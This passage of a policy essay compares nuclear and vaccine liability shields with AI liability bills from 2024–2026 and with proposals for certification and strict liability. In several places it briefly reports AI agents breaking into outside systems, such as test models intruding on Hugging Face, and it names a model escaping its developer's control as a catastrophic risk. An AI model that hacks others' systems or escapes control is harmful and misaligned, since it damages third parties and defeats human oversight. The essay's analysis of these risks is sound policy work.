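A 1954 law first let private companies own reactors. At hearings on the law, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned that an accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer owned. He wanted companies to buy whatever insurance they could and the government to cover losses above that.

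In 1955 Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, told Congress that his company was large enough to take substantial risks, though smaller companies might be deterred. By March 1956 he was saying that it would build its reactor but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Shavell's argument fits the second position better. Searing may have changed his position because he had thought harder about the danger, or because he had noticed that Congress was willing to help.

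In March 1957 McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois unless the law passed. All the company's civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to stop work if it lacked liability protection. Those clauses are better evidence than his testimony, because customers had agreed to them despite the risk of being left with unfinished plants. But the companies had started building without any protection. A reactor without fuel can't contaminate anyone, so they could build for years on the assumption that Congress would act in time.

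Chet Holifield, a California congressman, mocked companies that had campaigned for private ownership and then asked for government help. He saw the insurers' refusal to provide full cover as a warning about the danger. He wanted the government to build reactors itself, at isolated sites. Under his plan, the country could have had nuclear power without a limit on private liability, so the companies' threat applied only to private plants.

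### How the cost moved to reactor owners

By 1956 insurers had formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover for each reactor site. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957, required operators of large reactors to carry this insurance and added $500 million of government indemnity. It capped total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts that cap at about $5 billion in 2019 prices. The protection covered suppliers as well as the operator, so victims could be paid before anyone worked out whose part had failed.

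A congressional aide suggested the $500 million figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated reactors, had asked for unlimited indemnity so that victims would be fully compensated. In March 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the limit.

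Later amendments moved the cost from taxpayers to the industry. In 1965 Congress decided that the government's share would shrink as private insurance grew. In 1975 it added a pool by requiring the owners of all large reactors to share any accident costs above the insurance, up to $5 million per reactor. The pool reached $400 million when the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, and the government's share fell to zero.

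| Date | Private insurance | Reactor owners' pool | Government | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | – | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | – | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.0 billion | – | $15.5 billion |

Congress raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005. By 2025 it was about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A 5% surcharge can raise the total limit to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

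The industry accepted several obligations in return. Reactors need federal licences and undergo inspection. The 1957 Act also required a public hearing on each reactor and publication of an expert committee's safety reports. A 1966 amendment made companies give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires owners to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

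### Whether the limit weakens care

Residents near two planned reactors challenged the Act, and in 1977 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled its liability limit unconstitutional. Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarises his main objection, that the Act made a few citizens bear the cost of nuclear accidents. He also thought it encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling the next year. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the limit did not weaken the licensing process, and that the owner of a damaged plant might suffer the largest loss.

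The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania nine months later supported his argument. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million. An owner that expected such an accident would have had good reason to prevent it even if it owed the public nothing.

The argument is weaker for larger accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, leaving almost half of such damage uncovered.

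The pool also spares the owner most of the cost below the limit. Suppose a reactor does $16 billion of damage to its neighbours. An insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owner contributes at most $166 million to the pool for that reactor. Owners of other reactors pay nearly all the rest. A utility worth $50 billion therefore has about as much to lose from damage outside the plant as a company worth $166 million. The other owners have a reason to watch it closely, as Trout hopes members of an AI mutual would watch each other, but the maximum contribution is the same however careful an owner is.

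None of this measures the limit's effect on safety. Almost every commercial reactor in the United States has operated under the Act, so there is no similar group of reactors without a limit for comparison.

### What the nuclear subsidy is worth

Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get a guaranteed source of money at little cost to taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service describes this dispute without giving a dollar value for the subsidy.

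The figures in Arceneaux and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the damage that the $16.3 billion limit leaves uncovered. They put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Plant owners' own studies put the offsite cost of their most extreme accidents at between $6 billion and $57 billion. The highest figure exceeds the limit by about $40 billion. If one core accident in ten were that bad, the uncovered damage would average about $20 million a year, or a little over $200,000 per reactor. If every core accident were that bad, it would average about $2 million per reactor, but Three Mile Island shows that many would do far less harm.

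Owners with a single reactor paid an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for their first $500 million of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The subsidy therefore looks modest on average, unless the estimates badly understate the chance or cost of a disaster.

General Electric may not have been bluffing, even if the liability limit cost the public little on average. One very unlikely accident could have ruined the company, and no insurer would take on the whole risk, so the limit could have decided whether the company built reactors.

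### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

Vaccine makers had the same difficulty with a product that the government wanted to buy. According to *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*, Bruce Dull, an official at the Center for Disease Control, warned in a memo on 5 January 1976 that liability might drive the makers out of business, and recommended that the government indemnify them. He wrote the memo weeks before doctors identified a new swine flu virus at an army base in New Jersey, so the makers didn't invent the problem to get a better contract.

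In March President Ford called for vaccinating nearly all Americans, and in April Congress voted $135 million for the programme. On 24 May lawyers for Merrell, one of the vaccine makers, broke off contract talks and demanded that the government cover most of the legal costs. In June Parke-Davis announced that it was about to lose its insurance. By the end of July insurers had refused to cover the makers on any terms, and Time reported that the programme seemed close to collapse.

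The insurers objected to the size of the programme and the uncertainty of the law. Courts were increasingly applying strict liability to vaccines, and the makers had no control over what public clinics told patients. Even a harmless vaccine would have produced claims. If one person in 100,000 develops an illness each month, 400 out of 40 million vaccinated people will develop it within a month by chance. Some of them will blame the vaccine, and defending against their claims costs money.

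Congress passed *Public Law 94-380* on 12 August 1976, partly to get vaccine makers to take part in the swine flu programme. People who believed the vaccine had injured them could sue only the federal government, which could then recover money from a negligent maker. In return, the makers gave up their profit on the vaccine.

More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The expected pandemic never came, and thousands of people filed claims.

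The insurers had been right to expect claims, but that doesn't show that the protection made the manufacturers careless. The main mistake, if it was one, was to vaccinate so many people before the virus had spread. The government made that decision, so by taking on the liability it paid for the consequences of its own choice. A company that alone decides what to release has a weaker case for protection.

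### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 fund

In the 1980s parents sued the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming it had caused brain damage. Research since then has largely failed to confirm this. The Supreme Court later counted nine such suits from 1978 to 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated it might owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

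Withdrawing from a market is stronger evidence than threatening to, because the company gives up sales. Like the implant suppliers, the vaccine makers had other business they could protect by leaving. Low profits may have made the decision easier, but the rapid growth in lawsuits makes liability a likely cause.

The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2002) lists the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 among past limits on tort liability. The 1986 Act created a fund that pays for injuries without proof of fault. If a child develops a listed condition within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. Families must normally apply to the fund first, but they can refuse its award and sue. The Act covered medical care and lost earnings, and capped payments for pain and suffering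 at $250,000.

Makers pay for the fund through a levy on each dose, which they can pass on to buyers. In 1997 Congress set the levy at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, or $2.25 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The Act also required makers and doctors to report certain side effects, and makers still needed a federal licence for every vaccine.

A flat levy, like a flat insurance premium, gives a company no incentive to make a safer product. Lawsuits could have provided one, but in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that a maker should have designed a vaccine differently. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this left nobody to ensure that makers kept up with scientific advances. The majority thought Congress had chosen federal regulators and the fund to replace such lawsuits.

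Manufacturers improved the whooping cough vaccine after 1986. During the 1990s American doctors switched to a version with fewer side effects, so companies didn't need the threat of new design lawsuits to bring it to market. But Japan had used such a vaccine since 1981, and the earlier American lawsuits may have encouraged the work, so this history doesn't strongly support either side.

Senator Bill Frist made the same argument in 2005, saying companies would not produce vaccines without protection from lawsuits. A representative of trial lawyers replied that Merck, Wyeth, Novartis and Sanofi Pasteur were already investing without it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *ATLA Steamed Over Drug Law Provision* (2005). Sanofi had accepted a $100 million federal contract for bird flu vaccine. That disproves the broadest version of Frist's claim, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary childhood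 vaccines, because a maker with a large government order has guaranteed revenue to offset the risk of lawsuits.

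## What AI companies have asked lawmakers to do about liability

Nuclear and vaccine companies told Congress they would stop work unless it protected them from lawsuits, whereas AI companies have released their products first and lobbied afterwards. Much of that lobbying concerns safety duties, which require a company to take steps before anyone is hurt, such as testing a model or reporting an accident, while liability rules determine who pays after someone is hurt. A company can want more of one and less of the other, so its call for "regulation" may have nothing to do with lawsuits.

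### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued over a violation that injured people, damaged property or created an imminent threat. The penalty for a first violation would have been at most 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million.

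Those penalties were small for a large company. But the bill voided contract terms that shifted this liability to customers, and directed judges to disregard corporate structures a developer had set up to avoid paying. It gave injured people no new right to sue, though a developer's published safety plan could have helped them prove negligence under existing law.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would create legal uncertainty. Meta had an extra reason to object. It let anyone download its models, and the bill would have left it partly responsible for copies that others had cheaply modified. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered, supported the bill.

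In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if Senator Scott Wiener amended it. The company wanted to remove most of the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred, and to hold them responsible for catastrophes they caused. Courts would consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should not prescribe them.

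Anthropic was asking lawmakers to rely more on liability and less on safety rules. This also suited its finances at the time. It had raised several billion dollars, so it would have paid for only a fraction of the harm from a $50 billion catastrophe, while Google could have paid for all of it.

Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but adds no liability for harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed it at first and later pushed to toughen it, as Stanciuc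 (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

### The Illinois shield

OpenAI's clearest request for protection from lawsuits came in Illinois, where state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) explains that the bill would shield a frontier developer from liability if its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

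The protection in SB 3444 starts where the harm is greatest. If a careless developer's agent wrecked a power company's equipment, the developer could owe all of the damage if it came to $900 million, but would owe nothing if it came to $1.1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what reactor companies pay, but it guarantees victims a large fund, which SB 3444 did not.

A rich company would gain most from such a liability shield. If there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's negligence leads its model to cause $20 billion of property damage, the shield saves a developer with $100 billion in assets an average of about $200 million a year. It saves a start-up with $200 million in assets only about $2 million a year, because the start-up could not pay more than it has.

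OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Two law professors Munis interviewed disagreed. Anat Lior said the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the defendant's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get almost complete protection in return for a weak requirement.

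Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have held developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That bill would have exposed Anthropic to less liability than OpenAI, because Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude, while OpenAI has many teenage users and was already facing lawsuits over young people's deaths.

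The experts Munis consulted thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Illinois later enacted another bill, SB 315, which requires safety plans, incident reports and annual independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, who has often fought OpenAI over state laws, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised because he had expected the company to oppose audits.

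### Certification without the legal defence

Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, a developer could submit its model to an approved private body and, if certified, would have a defence against claims for injury or property damage. By September 2026, the bill had been reduced to what *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes as a process for choosing qualified organisations to assess AI risks. In that post, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, endorsed SB 813 and three other California bills, including SB 1119 on children's chatbots. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026.

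OpenAI therefore endorsed independent assessment without getting legal protection in return. It could still use a favourable assessment to help show reasonable care, but an unfavourable one would help a plaintiff.

### OpenAI's requests for national rules

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested the US AI Safety Institute could act as the main point of contact. That August, OpenAI (2025) warned California Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked the state to align its rules with national standards.

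Congress did not pass a national law, and OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane told Politico that he planned to get large states to pass similar laws that would become a national standard in practice. He thought those states would regulate AI anyway and that the question was what kind of rules they would choose. Politico described the resulting laws as adding little new liability for catastrophic harm.

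By September 2026 OpenAI wanted national rules to be mandatory. Lehane's post called for common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and monitoring of models for misbehaviour, but only for the few companies building the most capable models. OpenAI had found the Hugging Face intrusion in July and had just begun releasing Astra. Lehane wrote that the recent jump in capabilities had persuaded the company to back some bills it had not endorsed before.

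OpenAI's post does not ask Congress to limit or increase damages. But one of the safety duties it proposes could make lawsuits easier. Companies would have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models break into and materially access or alter.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for national rules, and in October Politico obtained a draft bill based on it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and admit outside evaluators.

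Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and the bill would bar all other federal agencies from halting a model.

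These figures resemble those in Illinois's SB 3444, under which victims could no longer recover money from a careless developer once damage exceeded $1 billion. Anthropic's draft instead uses $1 billion as the threshold above which the government may intervene beforehand. If officials expected a model to do $800 million of damage, the draft would not let them stop its release, but its reported terms would leave victims free to sue afterwards.

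Critics of Anthropic's draft AI safety bill focused on its high threshold for government action. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that, under the bill, the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people or one used for fraud. Safety advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

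Anthropic had an interest in limiting how many agencies could halt a model, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and OpenAI that month. But the framework was several months old, and its reported terms would not stop the commission from investigating or seeking a fine. The requirement to go to a judge also has a legitimate purpose, since a mistaken shutdown could cost a developer and its customers billions.

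### What preemption would do to lawsuits

Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. He objected to blocking the states without setting a national standard, so Anthropic's 2026 position is narrower than the ban and broadly consistent with his objection. OpenAI (2026) took a similar view in its June policy agenda, which supported preempting state laws on the same frontier risks once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework.

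A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states add stricter rules such as a second yearly safety audit, or a ceiling, which stops them. The House's main bill on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed a floor instead on 19 November, but by December Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

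Neither company's reported proposal lists ordinary negligence or product liability claims among the laws it would override. Preemption could still weaken those claims. If a state can no longer demand an incident report, an injured person may never see the evidence it would have contained. Preemption could also remove state safety rules whose violation can help prove negligence, though breaking a federal rule could serve the same purpose.

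Courts may bar more claims than the wording of a statute suggests. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag to a 1987 car, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. It did so even though the statute said that meeting federal standards did not exempt a company from common-law liability. An AI developer could make the same argument if a plaintiff claimed that the developer should have run a test that federal rules left optional. Lawmakers who want to preserve such claims would have to say that the federal duties are minimum requirements.

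A federal law can preempt state AI rules without reducing developers' liability. A Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would override certain state AI rules while imposing a duty of care on developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also let states offer stronger protection.

### Bills that would make suing easier

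Four other proposals would widen liability. They differ mainly in whether a victim has to prove that the company was careless.

| Proposal | Standard of fault | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, Senate, September 2025 | Negligence for design and warnings; strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect; liability for broken express warranties | Not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, Senate, autumn 2026 | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers: failing to use reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Not passed |
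| CLAIM Act, House, October 2026 | New claims against operators and developers over hacking | Draft |
| A5607, New Jersey, October 2026 | Strict liability for any injury to a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care | In an Assembly committee; passed by neither house |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). This would settle the question that the judge in Garcia's case answered only provisionally. The bill would cover businesses that deploy AI systems as well as those that develop them. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog about product liability defence, objected that Congress would be basing a national law on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone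 liable.

Hawley wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act with the Democrat Chris Murphy after the summer's intrusions. Before introducing it, Hawley said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill MeriTalk describes is stricter on developers than that, because "reasonable safeguards" is close to a negligence standard. If a company knows its agent can hack and accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet, a jury might find that careless but not reckless. The bill also adds criminal liability, and Murphy said company heads could go to prison.

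Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged the same senators to adopt strict liability for developers, under which the victim of an intrusion would not need to find out which safeguard had failed. Trahan's CLAIM Act, aimed at the same group of victims, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties include organisations that never used the product, such as Hugging Face in the case of OpenAI's test models.

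New Jersey's A5607 is the strictest and broadest of the four. Under existing state law, a claimant must show that a product was defective, but the National Law Review points out that the bill does not expressly require a defect. The bill also covers businesses that merely make a chatbot available. If a bakery's online assistant wrongly says a cake contains no nuts and a customer has an allergic reaction, both the bakery and the company that built the chatbot could owe damages. The bakery might be unable to pay, and its insurance policy might exclude the claim. Some small businesses would probably remove even useful chatbots rather than try to make them safer.

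### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any federal bill that hasn't passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and a sponsor will need to reintroduce it. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead Democratic sponsor. New Jersey's legislative session runs until January 2028, so A5607 does not face that deadline.

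Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier safety and cybersecurity, and lists the Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act among the possible measures. President Trump remains the main obstacle. He prefers voluntary commitments and has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

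Some Republicans, such as Hawley, would support wider liability, but others on his subcommittee talked mainly about competition with China. Safety duties look easier to pass than new rights to sue, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already asked for many of those duties.

### Europe's product liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

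A broader reform, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, survived. It was adopted in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. This helps victims particularly in AI cases, because most of the evidence about how a model behaved is on the developer's servers.

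The new rules would help some of the kinds of plaintiffs seen in American cases more than others. They cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a bereaved family could use them against a chatbot maker. Only individuals can claim, and damage to property used exclusively for work is not covered, so a business whose servers an AI agent had broken into would have to sue under another law. The directive also prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract, so terms of service saying that users rely on a chatbot at their own risk would not defeat a valid claim.

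American developers that sell in Europe face these rules whatever Congress does. They could delay European releases in response, but they could also delay them for other reasons, such as the EU's AI Act or privacy law.

### Ball's case for certification

The policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Gabriel Weil both doubt that current tort law will govern frontier AI well, but they propose nearly opposite remedies. Ball proposes an incentive and Weil a penalty, or a "carrot" and a "stick" in the terms of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025).

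Ball's main complaint about tort law is its uncertainty. "Reasonable care" has no settled meaning for a new technology, so a developer learns what it should have done only after a jury has heard about an accident, and different juries may disagree. A developer may also have to pay for what a customer chose to do with its model. Ball proposes that the government authorise private bodies to set safety standards and check developers against them. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse, much as the 1998 biomaterials law protects suppliers when another company makes a faulty implant.

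Specialist bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature, and would set them before an accident rather than after. The protection could also make companies more open. A developer that expects to be sued has a reason to keep fewer records, but a certified developer could share its test results with less fear that a plaintiff would use them against it.

The best objection is that a voluntary scheme would fail to attract companies that weren't already willing to buy the safety programme. In the earlier example, a product has a 2% yearly chance of causing $5 billion of harm. Suppose that all the harm would come from customers' misuse, and that a certificate requires the $10 million safety programme that cuts the risk to 0.5%. The giant, which would have bought the programme anyway, keeps $15 million a year without a certificate and $40 million with one, so it joins. The start-up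 keeps $40 million if it joins but $46 million if it skips the programme, so it stays outside.

Certification could also stop the giant from doing more than the standard requires. If spending another $5 million a year would halve the remaining risk, preventing $12.5 million of expected harm, the giant would spend it to reduce its liability without a certificate, but would save nothing by doing so with one. Ball relies on the private bodies to notice such precautions and raise the standard, but developers would choose among those bodies and could prefer a lenient one. Government oversight would reduce this danger only if officials could recognise a weak standard before an accident.

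### Weil's case for stronger tort liability

Weil argues that under negligence law, a company that takes every precaution a court would expect can still release a model that is too dangerous and owe nothing when someone is hurt. Strict liability makes the company consider whether to release the model at all, as well as how carefully to do it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model strict liability bill for frontier AI that follows the same reasoning. The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, which are a common way of shifting the risk.

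Strict liability doesn't solve Shavell's problem, because no company could pay for a true catastrophe. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. He would also require insurance, so a developer with few assets could not ignore the risk.

Suppose a release creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. The same flaw creates a 10% chance of a $100 million accident. Under ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay $10 million for the accident. To make the developer account for the catastrophe too, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened, because a 10% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected payment of $1 billion.

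The strongest objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the correct addition would be $100 million instead of $10 billion, and expert witnesses' estimates might differ by more than that factor of 100. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages will seldom be valid if they are ten or more times the compensation. A limit of nine times would hold the addition to $900 million, less than a tenth of what Weil's method requires in this example.

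Weil's plan still has an advantage over Ball's, because it compensates victims and rewards precautions that no regulator has thought of. Ball's would work better for harms that nobody could trace to a particular model, since lawsuits can't deter a company that no one can identify. The two could be combined if certification counted as evidence of care but didn't block claims. SB 813 seems to have ended up close to this.

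### Whether companies' positions follow their exposure

Some positions fit a company's legal exposure. Meta, which gives away its models, objected to being held responsible for modified copies. Anthropic, which doesn't allow children to use its models, backed liability for harm to children. But exposure doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI split over SB 3444, since they build similar models and both would have benefited from a shield against claims for catastrophes. Anthropic opposed the bill. It later circulated its own draft bill, which is not reported to contain a liability cap, even though it told investors that same month that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

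The liability shield in SB 3444 would not have covered most of the lawsuits OpenAI was facing in April 2026, because they concerned individual deaths. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion either, since no known AI incident has come near its thresholds. OpenAI must have supported the shield with a future disaster in mind, or because of the precedent Illinois would set for other states.

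Reputation and competition may explain more of the difference. Anthropic sells itself as the more careful company, and supporting immunity for mass deaths would have damaged that image. Opposing the bill could also embarrass a rival. Both companies may have learned from the public reaction to SB 3444 to avoid asking for immunity. If so, their later silence about damages does not mean they are content with the law.

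Cost is a simpler reason for both companies to prefer safety duties to liability. An audit costs a predictable amount each year, while a jury's award is hard to predict and could be thousands of times larger. OpenAI and Anthropic also already do much of the testing they want Congress to require. Both want the duties to apply only to the largest developers, so they are not using these rules to burden small start-ups.

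Under Anthropic's framework, that exemption would free a developer from the duties if, for example, it trained a very large model but earned $300 million a year from AI and spent $800 million on research. Such a developer would also be too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so neither the safety rules nor the threat of damages would give it enough reason to be careful.
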